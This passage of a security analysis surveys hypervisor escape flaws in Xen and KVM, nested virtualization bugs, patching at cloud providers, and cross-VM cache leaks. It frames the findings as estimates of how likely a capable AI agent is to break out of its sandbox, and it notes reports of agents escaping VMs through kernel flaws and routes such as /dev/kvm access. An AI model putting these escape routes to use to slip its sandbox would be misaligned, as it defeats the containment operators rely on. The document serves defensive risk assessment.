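The November flaws in Xen, a hypervisor that many clouds have used, are in the hypervisor itself. Xen lets one guest copy data to another if the owner of each piece of memory has granted permission. To save time on a batch of copies, Xen reuses permission checks it has already made, and in some cases it failed to check again when it should have. According to The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026), a malicious guest could use the two resulting flaws, CVE-2026-102703 and CVE-2026-102704, to read and change the memory of any other guest on the machine. These include dom0, the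 privileged guest that manages the others, and control of dom0 gives an attacker control of the host.

Every Xen version since 4.6, released in 2015, was vulnerable. The Xen Project published patches on 3 November for versions 4.17 and later, and knew of no other way to prevent an attack. It credited Anthropic with finding the flaws using its Claude model. A team at the company CodeAnt AI later reported them independently.

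Three other recent flaws in KVM, Januscape, Zapscape and CVE-2026-99312, depend on nested virtualization and belong to the next section.

### Two counts that seem to disagree

The Insinuator review lists seven escapes or groups of escapes from 2007 to 2012, in VMware, Xen and KVM. Only two involved what the reviewer considered core functions of a hypervisor, such as scheduling and isolation. The other five were in additions like the graphics driver, the handling of disk files and the tools that VMware installs inside a guest. Working escape code existed for these five, but nobody had published any for the two core cases.

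Seven cases are a very small sample, and the reviewer warned against concluding much from them. Reclassifying one case as core would raise the core share from 29% to 43%, and some cases could be reclassified. For example, the review counts a 2012 flaw in the interface between Xen and its guests as outside the core, although that interface is part of the hypervisor. The list does contain a suggestive coincidence between two separately written programs. VMware fixed an overflow in its virtual floppy drive in 2012, three years before VENOM exposed one in QEMU's. Both programs had errors in the same obsolete device, much as Knight and Leveson's students had made errors on the same geometry.

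The US standards agency NIST published a larger count in *A Methodology for Enabling Forensic Analysis Using Hypervisor Vulnerabilities Data* (Chandramouli, Singhal and colleagues, 2019). The paper's search of the US national vulnerability database for 2016 and 2017 found 83 flaws in Xen and 20 in KVM, which it sorted by the function that contained the fault.

| Function | Xen | KVM |
|---|---|---|
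| Memory management in software | 34 | 5 |
| Input, output and networking | 24 | 4 |
| Interrupts and timers | 7 | 3 |
| Virtual processors | 6 | 4 |
| Requests from guest to hypervisor (hypercalls) | 3 | 1 |
| Handling of VM exits | 1 | 2 |
| Management software and add-ons | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 83 | 20 |

Memory management, a core hypervisor function, ranks first for both products in the NIST count. This differs from the 2013 review mainly because the NIST researchers counted flaws of every kind, and most flaws are not escapes. Of the 20 flaws in KVM, 17 could cause a denial of service, such as a crash, while only three could raise an attacker's privileges and two could let an attacker run code. Some flaws had several effects. Of the 83 in Xen, 48 could cause a denial of service, 33 could raise privileges and eight could let an attacker run code.

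Xen's memory figure also reflects paravirtualization, an older way of running guests in which a modified guest kernel calls the hypervisor to change the guest's page tables. Xen must check each change in software, and Chandramouli and colleagues attribute many flaws to the complexity of this code.

The KVM column probably understates the danger from devices. The researchers searched the database for "Xen" and "KVM", but most of KVM's virtual devices are in QEMU, and an entry for a QEMU flaw may not mention KVM. The comparison between the columns is also doubtful. Xen had about four times as many known flaws as KVM, and the researchers suggest this was partly because it had more users. There seems to be no equally detailed count for the years since 2017.

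### Why devices dominated, and whether they still do

Most escapes published before 2026 came through devices because devices made up most of the attack surface, the code and interfaces that untrusted code can reach. Some of the code that emulates a complete PC reproduces the intricate behaviour of hardware that hardly anyone still uses, so few people have reason to read it. Meanwhile, processors took over much of the separation of guests' memory, which left less hypervisor code to attack.

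Researchers' habits reinforced the pattern. The Insinuator reviewer advised anyone looking for new escapes to start with the additional interfaces. People who follow that advice will find flaws there, so the next count will appear to confirm the pattern.

The table sets out the cases by where the faulty code ran and how far anyone is known to have taken the flaw.

| Case | Faulty component | Where the code ran | Strongest known use |
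|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudburst, 2009 | Virtual graphics card | Host process | Researcher's demonstration |
| VENOM, 2015 | Virtual floppy controller | Host process | Researcher's report |
| ESXi, 2018 | Virtual network card | Host process | Researchers' demonstration |
| VMware, 2025 | Guest–host channel, folder sharing, ESXi kernel | Host process and kernel | Reported attacks |
| ITScape, 2026 | Virtual interrupt controller | Host kernel | Researcher's demonstration |
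| PwnEscape, 2026 | Linux networking | Host kernel | Bounty; leak shown in production |
| Xen, November 2026 | Copying between guests | Hypervisor | Report to the Xen Project |

The 2026 cases are all in code with full control of the machine, while the older ones began in a host process that an operator could at least try to confine. But ITScape's interrupt controller is itself an emulated device, which KVM runs inside the kernel for speed. Escapes through core code also predate 2026. The NIST researchers reproduced two from 2016 and 2017 for their forensic experiments, both of which used Xen's memory management to take over dom0. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that attacks have moved from devices to the core.

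The sample also depends heavily on a few people. Kim found ITScape and the August flaw in the same controller, and The Hacker News (2026) also credits him with Zapscape. If he had studied a different subject, KVM flaws would be much less prominent in the 2026 record.

Operators of agent sandboxes now have less to gain from removing devices. MicroVMs have largely solved the problem that the older escapes exposed, and the remaining flaws are in parts that are harder to remove. Firecracker, for example, has no graphics card or floppy drive, so nothing like Cloudburst or VENOM could affect it. Removing a device would deal with PwnEscape only if the sandbox could do without a network, and every virtual machine needs interrupts and memory.

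### Demonstrations, bounties and attacks

The public learned of Cloudburst, the ESXi escape of 2018 and ITScape from researchers' demonstrations. A demonstration proves that a flaw can be exploited on some machine, usually one the researcher has set up for the purpose. It is weaker evidence that the flaw can be exploited in a commercial cloud, whose operator may have changed the software or added other defences.

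Bounty programmes pay for flaws and can impose conditions on the proof. Google's kvmCTF, which opened in June 2024, provides a physical host running one guest. A participant reserves time in the guest and tries to attack the host using a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, and success yields a secret string that serves as proof. Google (2024) specifies that the flaw must be in the KVM part of the host's kernel. The prizes, according to SC Media's *Google unveils new KVM bug bounty program*, are:

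- $250,000 for a full escape
- $100,000 for writing to any chosen address in memory
- $50,000 for reading from any chosen address, or for a more limited "relative" write, which reaches only memory at some distance from a fixed point
- $20,000 for a denial of service
- $10,000 for a relative read

kvmCTF's rules limit what it can reveal. The news site Techzine notes that they exclude flaws in QEMU, so the programme does not test the component that contained the VENOM flaw. PwnEscape would apparently not qualify either, since it is in the kernel's networking code. The host runs only one guest, so participants cannot demonstrate an attack on another guest. If few participants win, that will be evidence about the security of KVM's own code, but not of a whole cloud platform.

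Vercel's contest was broader because its target was a working commercial product. The company announced it on 18 August 2026 with $1 million in total prizes and, according to Techzine, a maximum of $50,000 per report. Vercel refused to pay for flaws that participants had found only by reading code, saying "we need to see the boundary break." Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that his was the only finding in the highest severity category in the final results. Wallen reports in *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* that the reward was $50,000.

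Participants in a large public contest to attack a well-built sandbox found only one way to reach the host, which suggests the sandbox was strong. But an attacker needs only one, and this one would have worked against many other companies' systems too.

Of the cases in the table, only the VMware flaws of 2025 were reported to have been used in real attacks. When The Hacker News reported PwnEscape, it was not in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. The Xen Project's November advisory does not mention any attacks, but it does not rule them out.

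### What the record cannot show

The age of the flaws is the best evidence of how incomplete the record is. The Xen flaws had been in released versions for about eleven years when the project announced them, and VENOM had gone unnoticed for about as long. An automatically written summary at Intruder dates PwnEscape to Linux 2.6.27, which came out in 2008. If that is right, the flaw was present during almost the whole history described here, including the years when Amazon designed Firecracker. Any count of flaws made in 2020 would have left out the Xen flaws and PwnEscape, and a count made today must leave out others.

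Attacks can go unrecorded even when the flaw is known. Chandramouli and colleagues launched their two Xen escapes on a test machine and then tried to reconstruct them. The log of system calls showed that the attacking program had loaded a module into its guest's kernel, but not how the module had used Xen's memory management. The attacker could also have altered or deleted the log, because it came from inside the attacker's own guest. Inspecting the guest's memory from outside gave better evidence, but each inspection paused the guest for about 0.036 seconds. It also worked only while the attack was under way, and an attacker could time an attack to avoid it. A cloud provider may miss an attack because it does not collect such evidence, or may detect one and prefer to keep it private.

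The large cloud providers also run their own modified hypervisors. A provider may have removed the component that a public advisory covers, or added a flaw that outsiders have had no chance to find.

Nobody can calculate a rate of escapes per machine-hour from the record, because providers do not publish how many hours their virtual machines have run and there is no complete list of escapes. Such a rate would also be the wrong one for an agent that was trying to get out, since nearly all of those hours belong to web servers, databases and other programs that never attacked anything. The relevant figure is the chance of success per serious attempt. If 1,000 independent and equally capable attempts had all failed, one could say with 95% confidence that this chance was below about 0.3%, but the number of attempts is unknown and some have succeeded.

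### Are escapes rare because they are difficult or because they were expensive?

Few publicly known cloud break-ins began in another customer's virtual machine, although strangers have shared hardware in clouds for about twenty years and some of them have been criminals and spies. If escapes were easy, there would probably be many more. Most intruders have had simpler methods available, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting badly configured storage, and virtual machines have been strong enough to make those methods the better choice.

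Escapes have been rare, but one objection is that this reflects the effort they required as much as the strength of the isolation. Until recently, an escape required months of work from a few specialists. Anyone who had one would use it sparingly, since each use risked exposing the flaw and getting it fixed. Escapes may become more common if they take less work to develop.

Several events of 2026 suggest that the effort needed to find and exploit such flaws is falling. pwn.ai found the basic flaw behind PwnEscape within three days of taking up Vercel's challenge, using a research system that relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for reasoning. Claude found the Xen flaws, which human reviewers had missed since 2015. The most explicit comparison comes from a browser attack. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security firm XBOW broke out of Chrome's sandbox by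 combining three flaws. The firm estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months for such an attack. XBOW's first attempt took two months, and the next, in August 2026, took six days.

XBOW sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in the comparison, which sets months of human work against six calendar days. Many agents ran in parallel during those days, and the comparison leaves out their cost. A browser also differs from a hypervisor, although Google offers the same $250,000 for a complete attack on Chrome as for a full escape from KVM, which suggests that it regards the two as similarly difficult. The three days for PwnEscape cover only the discovery of the flaw, and the full escape took longer to build. People at pwn.ai also directed the search and checked its results, so the case shows cheaper expert research, not an agent escaping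 by itself.

Even with those discounts, the reply is the stronger argument for anyone choosing a value of p2. The attackers in the historical record had to spend scarce expert time on each attempt. An operator who runs capable agents in a sandbox has put that expertise inside it, and each further attempt takes few extra resources. The operator should therefore not estimate the risk from the small number of past attacks.

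Automated searching also helps the people who repair the software. Anthropic reported the Xen flaws, and the Xen Project had patches ready when it announced them. If automated searches remove old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, escapes could eventually become harder to find again. Nobody knows yet whether that will happen, and meanwhile machines remain vulnerable during the patch gap, the time between when a fix is written and when it is installed. Installing the Xen fix on XCP-ng, a platform built on Xen, meant restarting every host. The Hacker News reported that three releases of the Debian operating system still had the vulnerable version a day after the announcement, and the advisory contained no patch for Xen 4.6 to 4.16.

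## Flaws in nested virtualization

In the formulas for layered isolation, s stood for the extra risk to a host from letting guests run their own virtual machines. Nobody has measured s, but it is clearly above zero. Between July and November 2026, researchers published three ways for a guest to attack its host through KVM's nesting code for Intel and AMD processors. A fourth dates from 2021.

### What L0 has to get right

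L0 runs L2 using a control structure that L1 wrote. Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero, Google's zero-day research team, explained in 2021 that KVM must check every field it carries over into the structure the processor loads. Wilhelm expected KVM's nesting code to contain complex logic errors and called it "a perfect target for manual code review."

L0 must also keep L1's state separate from L2's. Each has its own registers, interrupts and page tables, and L0 swaps one set for the other whenever control passes between them. Several less serious flaws in KVM's code for AMD processors came from mistakes in keeping the two apart. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43133* describes one in which KVM used L2's control structure instead of L1's. In another, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45987*, KVM did not properly update a saved copy of the interrupt state after L2 ran, which could make one of L2's virtual processors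 hang.

TuxCare's *CVE-2026-46076* (2026) describes a flaw that let L2 send some requests to L0 as if it were L1. The developers who fixed it found that the specification for these requests did not cover this situation, so they followed the processor's ordinary behaviour instead. Gaps like this are one reason careful programmers can still make mistakes when implementing nesting.

### Shadow paging comes back into use

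L0's remaining job is to merge two sets of page tables, and the worst flaws of 2026 were in or near the code that does this. That code is older than nesting. Before processors could follow a second page table, a hypervisor had to combine the guest's table with its own in software. KVM kept the result in a shadow page table, gave it to the processor, and updated it whenever the guest changed its table.

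Modern Intel and AMD processors follow both tables themselves, so KVM doesn't need its shadow code for ordinary guests. When a guest acts as a hypervisor, KVM has to use that code again to handle the extra translation that L2's memory needs, according to Claranet (2026), a company that manages servers for customers. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* also says that nesting forces KVM back through this "legacy" code.

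The shadow table is hard to keep correct because changes by either L1 or L0 can make an entry out of date. Suppose L2 uses location A in its apparent physical memory. L1's table maps A to B, L0's table maps B to the real location C, and the shadow table maps A directly to C. L0 must delete that shadow entry if L1 later maps A somewhere else or if L0 takes C back for another purpose. Otherwise, L2 keeps its access to C, which may now hold another customer's data or part of the host's kernel.

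The shadow tables occupy memory that L0 allocates and reclaims as guests need it. Before releasing a table, L0 must therefore account for every reference to it. Code that keeps using memory after releasing it has a use-after-free flaw, and all three of the major 2026 flaws on Intel and AMD hosts are of this kind.

### Four cases

Wilhelm found CVE-2021-29657 while reading KVM's nesting code for AMD, having earlier found flaws in the Intel version. KVM checked the control structure that L1 had written and then copied it, and L1 could alter it between the two steps. This became exploitable only after the way KVM allocates memory for nesting changed in October 2020. The flaw could give a guest access to the host processor's settings. Wilhelm was confident that this access gave control of the host, but needed several weeks to prove it by running code there.

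As far as Wilhelm knew, this was the first public account of an escape from KVM that did not rely on a flaw in QEMU or a similar program. The developers fixed the KVM flaw about five months after it became exploitable, so few production systems ever ran an affected kernel.

The Januscape flaw had been in KVM for almost 16 years. Hyunwoo Kim, who also found ITScape, discovered that KVM could reuse a shadow page of the wrong type, lose track of what it held, and write to memory it no longer owned. Paganini (2026) reports in *Januscape* that Kim's public code only crashes the host, and that Kim has held back a complete version that runs code on it. A crash still stops every virtual machine on the host. Kim had used Januscape as a zero-day in Google's kvmCTF contest, and Google paid $250,000 for it, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*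 (2026).

The flaw is in KVM itself, so clouds that have replaced QEMU with their own software are no safer. Confining the VMM does not help either. Cozystack, a platform that runs each customer's cluster on virtual machines, told its users in *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* that its unprivileged containers and system-call filters would not stop the attack, because the attack uses the normal KVM interface that every virtual machine needs.

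Other people had been finding errors in the same code. In March 2026 two Amazon engineers reported a use-after-free in shadow paging that they had found by fuzzing (feeding a program many automatically generated inputs). Red Hat opened *Bug 2453803 (CVE-2026-23401)* (2026), apparently for the same flaw, two days after that report became public. Another flaw followed in May, and Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) calls it closely related to Januscape.

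Kim reported Zapscape on 11 July, five days after publishing Januscape. KVM checked that a shadow table was still valid, then carried out a step that could invalidate the table, and kept using it. The fix runs the check after that step instead. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* traces the flaw to a change of 8 July 2020. This time Kim published code that runs commands on the host with full privileges, but said it was "not a weaponized exploit that runs immediately" in a cloud. The Hacker News notes that the code targets Linux 7.1.3, one of the releases that had delivered the Januscape fix a month earlier. Operators who had installed that release were still vulnerable to Zapscape.

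CVE-2026-99312 has the best evidence from a working cloud. Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security found it and reported it through the bounty programme of DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers gained read access to about 127 GB of the host's memory from a virtual machine they had rented there. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' virtual machines. They tested writing only on their own server, where the guest changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory. They did not take over the host, but the flaw gave access to any part of its memory, and Wilhelm regards the ability to write to a host's page tables as equivalent to full control.

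| | CVE-2021-29657 | Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) | Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) | CVE-2026-99312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | AMD | Intel and AMD | AMD, and Intel in some configurations | AMD |
| Affected Linux versions | 5.10 to 5.12-rc6 | From August 2010 until fixes such as 6.18.38 and 7.1.3 | From 5.9 until fixes such as 6.18.42 and 7.1.6 | 5.15, 6.0, and from 6.1 until fixes such as 6.18.64 and 7.3.5 |
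| Origin | October 2020 | 1 August 2010 | 8 July 2020 | 2022 |
| Report to developers | Early 2021 | By June 2026 | 11 July 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
| Fix | End of March 2021 | 19 June 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| Disclosure | 2021 | 6 July 2026 | 6 August 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Strongest demonstration | Code run on the host | Code run on the host, unpublished | Commands run on the host as administrator | Reading at DigitalOcean, writing on a test server |

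In every case the attacker needed control of a guest's kernel, as in most of the older escapes, and a host with nested virtualization enabled. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports tests in which AI agents escaped virtual machines through kernel flaws.

A program outside a virtual machine can sometimes meet the same conditions by creating one. Linux programs start KVM guests through a file called /dev/kvm, and whoever starts a guest controls its kernel. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux, any user can open this file by default, so an ordinary user could exploit Januscape to become the machine's administrator. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) explains that Ubuntu restricts the file to trusted users and that an unprivileged container cannot normally use it, but a privileged one may. A platform therefore exposes its host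 kernel to these flaws if it gives an agent's container access to /dev/kvm so that the agent can start its own microVMs.

### The repair that created CVE-2026-99312

In 2022 the kernel's developers fixed an earlier flaw in nested virtualization, CVE-2022-3344. When L2 stops, L0 must restore L1's state, including L1's control structure and the pointer to the page tables that confine L1. According to Terra Security's researchers, the 2022 fix restored the control structure after one kind of reset but did not restore the pointer. L1 could then resume with a pointer to memory that the kernel had already released, and the processor would treat whatever that memory held next as L1's page table.

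The error remained for just under four years and also affected kernels older than the 2022 fix that introduced it. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) lists Linux 5.15, which dates from 2021, among the vulnerable series, presumably because maintainers had copied the fix into it. Operators who kept their old kernels patched would have received the new flaw along with the repair.

Such mistakes are easy to make because there are many cases to handle. If L2 can stop in ten ways and L0 has ten pieces of state to restore, there are 100 combinations to get right. An eleventh piece of state adds ten more, spread over code that several people may have written. A reviewer can see that a change restores the control structure, but must know the whole design to notice that the line restoring the pointer is missing.

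Flaws can also differ between processors. KBY Technologies explains that the situation behind CVE-2026-99312 cannot arise on Intel, because Intel hardware always passes the corresponding reset signal to the hypervisor. A developer who knew the Intel code well could reasonably have missed the problem on AMD. Intel's design has its own hazards, such as a flaw described in SUSE's *CVE-2026-64562* in which KVM could free a control structure while something still pointed to it.

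One faulty repair does not show that repairs to nesting code usually go wrong, and nobody seems to have counted the ones that caused no trouble. In CVE-2021-29657, similarly, an unrelated change to memory allocation turned a harmless error into an escape. Both cases suggest that testing a change to this code in isolation is not enough. The November 2026 fix is somewhat broader than the one it corrects, because KVM now resets its memory-management state every time this kind of reset occurs.

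### Arm, Hyper-V and Xen

In September 2026 Kim disclosed a similar flaw on Arm processors, CVE-2026-89775, which also affects KVM only when nesting is switched on. KVM sometimes failed to clear old entries from the processor's cache of address translations, so a guest could still read and write memory that the host had reclaimed. Kim says a guest can use this to escape, but has not published code that does so. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) reports that nesting on Arm is experimental, needs recent hardware and is off by default, which means that far fewer hosts were at risk. The flaw was also recent, since the affected code appeared in Linux 6.16 and the maintainer who reviewed the fix thought the dangerous behaviour began only with 6.17.

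Xen and Microsoft's Hyper-V also support nesting, and on Intel and AMD hardware they, like KVM, must check L1's structures, merge page tables and restore state. KVM gets a large share of the attention because almost every big cloud except Microsoft's Azure runs on it, as Wilhelm points out, and because its source code is public and Google pays people who report its flaws. Outsiders cannot read Hyper-V's source in the same way. The KVM cases therefore cannot show which hypervisor handles nesting best, and an operator should not assume that moving to another one would reduce s.

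### Disagreement over severity

Vendors usually rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. The Linux kernel's security-catalogue team gave CVE-2026-99312 a score of 8.8. Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6 and, according to The Hacker News, counted denial of service as the only effect.

Red Hat's page on Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) helps to explain the gap between the scores for CVE-2026-99312. The page lists Red Hat's score of 7.8 for Januscape beside the 8.8 on cve.org, the public catalogue's website. The two scores differ only because Red Hat rated the attack as complex and cve.org did not. The same disagreement over CVE-2026-99312 would account for one point of the gap. The other 2.2 points are accounted for if the attacker is also assumed to be unable to read or change any data,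 in which case the CVSS formula gives exactly 5.6.

That assumption is hard to defend, because researchers had used the flaw to gain access to 127 GB of a cloud provider's memory. Red Hat may have dropped the assumption quickly. KBY Technologies, writing a day after The Hacker News, found that Red Hat differed from the kernel team only on complexity, which would make Red Hat's score 7.8.

Zapscape received similar treatment. Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 7.0, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* mentions only instability and denial of service, although Kim's published code runs commands on the host. Red Hat scored a lesser flaw, *CVE-2025-40026*, at 5.5, compared with 7.9 on cve.org, partly because the two disagreed on whether the harm could spread beyond the faulty component. This is the most important question for nested virtual machines because the answer determines whether a fault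 in a guest stays in the guest.

An operator who treats only scores above 7 as urgent would have installed the fix for CVE-2026-99312 immediately under one rating and waited under the other. CVSS base scores also don't account for who uses the machine. KBY Technologies considers the flaw about as bad as a hypervisor flaw can be on a host shared by strangers, but a much smaller risk where one organization controls every guest. An organization that runs capable agents in its own guests should probably treat the host as if strangers shared it, because it can't vouch for everything that runs in those guests.

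### From a published fix to a patched host

Linux developers merge fixes in public before the researcher explains the flaw. Januscape's fix entered the main kernel on 19 June, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems*, 17 days before Kim disclosed the flaw. The interval was 16 days for both Zapscape and CVE-2026-99312. In that time, anyone who recognized the change as a security fix could have started work on an attack while most hosts were still vulnerable. The Hacker News found no reports of CVE-2026-99312 being used outside research, but noted that no guidance exists for detecting past attempts.

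Distributions then need time to package the repaired kernel for their users. Five days after the Januscape disclosure, Ubuntu still listed a fix as pending for all seven releases it covered. Claranet had no ready-made package for its hosts running Proxmox, a virtualization platform. Talos Linux, the system underneath many Cozystack clusters, had no image with a repaired kernel on the day of disclosure, so its users could only change settings to reduce their exposure. Debian still marked its stable releases as vulnerable to CVE-2026-99312 on 21 November, three days after the details came out.

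A cloud provider then has to get the repaired kernel running on every host, which usually means restarting each one. *CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) patch campaign* (Levrard, 2026) gives an unusually full account of this work at OVHcloud, a French provider that runs about a million virtual machines on tens of thousands of KVM hosts. The company learned of Januscape on 7 July. Its engineers found that the public code crashed an unpatched host in about two minutes, and they had their own repaired kernel by that evening. Installing it on every host took until the 11th day.

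OVHcloud considered less disruptive alternatives to restarting. Moving every running virtual machine to a repaired host would have avoided interrupting customers but taken months, so the company did this only for critical services, including more than 4,300 virtual machines that run databases. It rejected live patching, which changes a kernel without a restart, because hosts would have to allow changes to their running kernels, making an intruder harder to detect.

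On the first night of restarts, 20 to 30 of 6,000 hosts failed to come back up on their own, and several virtual machines lost data, probably because a restart interrupted them while they were writing to disk. OVHcloud limited its public announcements during the work because customers who heard about the flaw might have tried the published code on its hosts. Levrard expects to have to repeat the whole process as researchers publish more kernel flaws.

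DigitalOcean made the opposite choice about live patching. Lisko's *Patching at Fleet Scale, Twice* describes how the company live-patched most of its hosts and used slower methods for several hundred with older kernels. It finished eight days after disclosure, with no confirmed effect on customers. In November it live-patched its hosts again for CVE-2026-99312. Live patching was faster and less disruptive in these two examples, but the weaker kernel protection that concerned OVHcloud is a real drawback, which patching time doesn't measure.

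### Switching nesting off

An operator can avoid the wait by disabling nested virtualization on the host. This blocks guests from using any of the four escapes, even on a kernel without the fixes. Red Hat, Ubuntu and Cozystack recommended it for Januscape. The change takes effect only when the operator stops the guests and reloads KVM or restarts the host, and it breaks any software that depends on nesting.

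Some operators lose nothing by turning off nested virtualization. Cozystack's virtual machines did not need it and had it only because it was on by default, and the company suggested that users could leave it off permanently. Turning it off was harder for OVHcloud. Levrard explains that the company could not see which customers relied on nesting, and that its own system needed the feature to move running virtual machines between hosts. In *Zapscape KVM escape exploit*, a discussion on a forum for small hosting companies, a provider called MikeA offered refunds to customers who needed nesting.

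Three serious nesting flaws in five months make a good case for leaving nesting off wherever nobody uses it. Disabling it removes s from the formulas but leaves the rest of the risk. It would not have stopped ITScape, the Xen flaws of November, or PwnEscape, which *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM* (Cimpanu, 2026) attributes to the host's networking code.

### Which clouds offer nesting, and who needs it

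Cloud providers differ in whether they allow nested virtualization, and some allow it on only some processors. Many of the clouds Terra Security surveyed were not vulnerable to CVE-2026-99312 because they had not enabled nesting on AMD hosts, but DigitalOcean had. Google's cloud and Azure offer nesting with restrictions that Kata users have to check.

Amazon's position on nested virtualization was changing in early 2026. When the report from its engineers appeared on a security mailing list, Obenour (2026) asked in *Re: KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* whether they had found the flaw during "Amazon's work to enable nested virtualization on AWS". If so, a large provider was sensibly fuzzing the code before relying on it. Smaller companies seem to enable nesting routinely. A provider writing as AnthonySmith in the forum thread *KVM exploit CVE-2026-53359 Januscape, hypervisor crash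 with guest root potential* called it "pretty standard now."

Demand for nested virtualization comes from companies that run microVMs inside rented virtual machines, but also from other cloud customers. Wilhelm mentions that some Windows security features run on a hypervisor, so a Windows machine in a cloud needs nesting to use them. Other customers run emulators to test software for another operating system.

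A provider can serve these customers without exposing everyone by offering nesting only on request and keeping the virtual machines that use it on separate hosts. An attacker who exploited a flaw like Januscape would then reach other nesting customers, but not the majority who never asked for the feature. The provider would lose some flexibility in placing virtual machines, and if it depends on nesting to move running ones, as OVHcloud does, it would have to find another way to move them.

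A company that runs agents in microVMs on a rented machine has a second nesting setting to consider, the one in its own L1. It needs its provider to allow nesting at L0, but its agents in L2 rarely need to run virtual machines themselves. L1 may well be running KVM, which has nesting on by default. Unless the company or its VMM turns that off, an agent with administrator rights in its microVM may be able to use the nesting code in L1, and a single flaw in the nesting code could let the agent escape both the microVM and the rented machine. With nesting disabled in L1, an agent would have to take over L1 by some other route before it could use any of the four escapes against the provider's host.

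## Laboratory measurements of leaks between virtual machines

Every escape described so far depended on a software mistake. Even if an operator fixed all of those mistakes and turned nesting off, the guests would still share a processor, and one guest can sometimes work out another's data from how that processor behaves. Researchers have mostly measured such leaks on their own machines, but in 2025 a team stole a key this way inside a commercial cloud.

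### How data gets past a correct boundary

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory. A program that times its own reads can tell whether a value came from a cache, and if it shares the cache with another program, it learns something about what the other program has been using. Giner and colleagues write that caches "inherently introduce timing side channels." This can happen even when the page tables are correct, because the program reads only its own memory.

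Timing usually reveals only which memory a program used, but speculative execution can also expose what the memory contained. While a processor waits for a slow result, it predicts what the program will do next and starts doing it. The predictions come from branch predictors, which record how earlier decisions in the code turned out. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache. The discarded work may have used data that the program had no right to read, and the state of the cache can then reveal that data. Programs share predictors as well as caches, so code in one guest can influence the processor's predictions when it runs other code.

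Guests may take turns on a core or use it at the same time. Simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which Intel sells as hyperthreading, makes one physical core appear as two, and both share its innermost cache.

### An old flaw in a public cloud

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), also known as Foreshadow, is one of the oldest known flaws in speculative execution, discovered by researchers in January 2018. The "L1" in its name refers to the innermost cache, not a guest hypervisor. In one error case, Intel processors up to the Coffee Lake generation skipped the hypervisor's page table and speculatively used whatever that cache held. A guest could read data from the host or another guest if it was in the cache at the time.

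Newer processors fix the leak in hardware. On older ones, *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues) reports that only giving up the extended page table stops it completely, which slows the system too much. Cloud providers instead try to leave nothing worth reading in the cache. They flush it before a guest resumes, and they use core scheduling, which lets guests share a core only if they trust each other. A strict version also pauses the core's other hardware thread whenever the hypervisor runs. The table shows what data, other than its own, a hostile guest can still read under each combination of these defenses.

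| Cache flushing | SMT without core scheduling | Core scheduling | Strict core scheduling, or SMT off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Host and other guests | Host and other guests | Host and other guests |
| Only after some hypervisor code | Host and other guests | Host | Some host data |
| Every time a guest resumes | Host and other guests | Host | Nothing |

Amazon and Google used the middle combination, which protects guests from each other but leaves the host's data exposed. Linux developers doubted that anyone could exploit this gap in practice. Hertogh and colleagues did so by combining L1TF with a common pattern in KVM's code that can make a processor speculatively load memory outside an array's bounds. Together, the two flaws let a guest choose what the hypervisor brought into the cache, including another guest's memory. Developers considered the pattern harmless by itself, although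 Google had tried in 2020 to remove every instance it could find in KVM.

With both companies' permission, the researchers rented whole machines through ordinary customer accounts, so that only their own virtual machines were at risk. On Google's N1 machines, they used one virtual machine to steal a web server's private key from another in 25 of 28 attempts. A successful attempt took 14.2 hours on average, including about 25 minutes to read the key. The first step alone took anywhere from half an hour to three days.

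Hertogh and colleagues made ten attempts alongside three guests added only to generate heavy cache, disk and network traffic. All ten succeeded, in an average of 15.2 hours. This is evidence against the usual objection to such experiments, that a real cloud is too busy for delicate timing.

On Amazon's C5 machines, the same attack read the host's data but not any guest's, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps guest memory out of its own address space. In its disclosure report, VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind the attack, therefore describes customer data as at direct risk on Google's cloud but not on Amazon's. Neither company's monitoring detected the work, which lasted several months. Google paid a bounty of more than $150,000, the largest its cloud programme had awarded, and both companies installed a fix that removes the pattern from KVM. Nobody outside the big providers knows how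 many of their machines still have processors with the 2018 flaw.

### Leaks on newer processors

VMScape, which a group at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, works on much newer hardware. A guest could read QEMU's memory by influencing the predictors that the host used while running QEMU. SC Media lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake as vulnerable. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, the leak ran at 32 bytes a second on Zen 4, and the researchers obtained a disk-encryption key in 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). About 98.7% of the bytes were correct, but the full attack succeeded only 43% of the time, so an attacker would need two or three tries on average.

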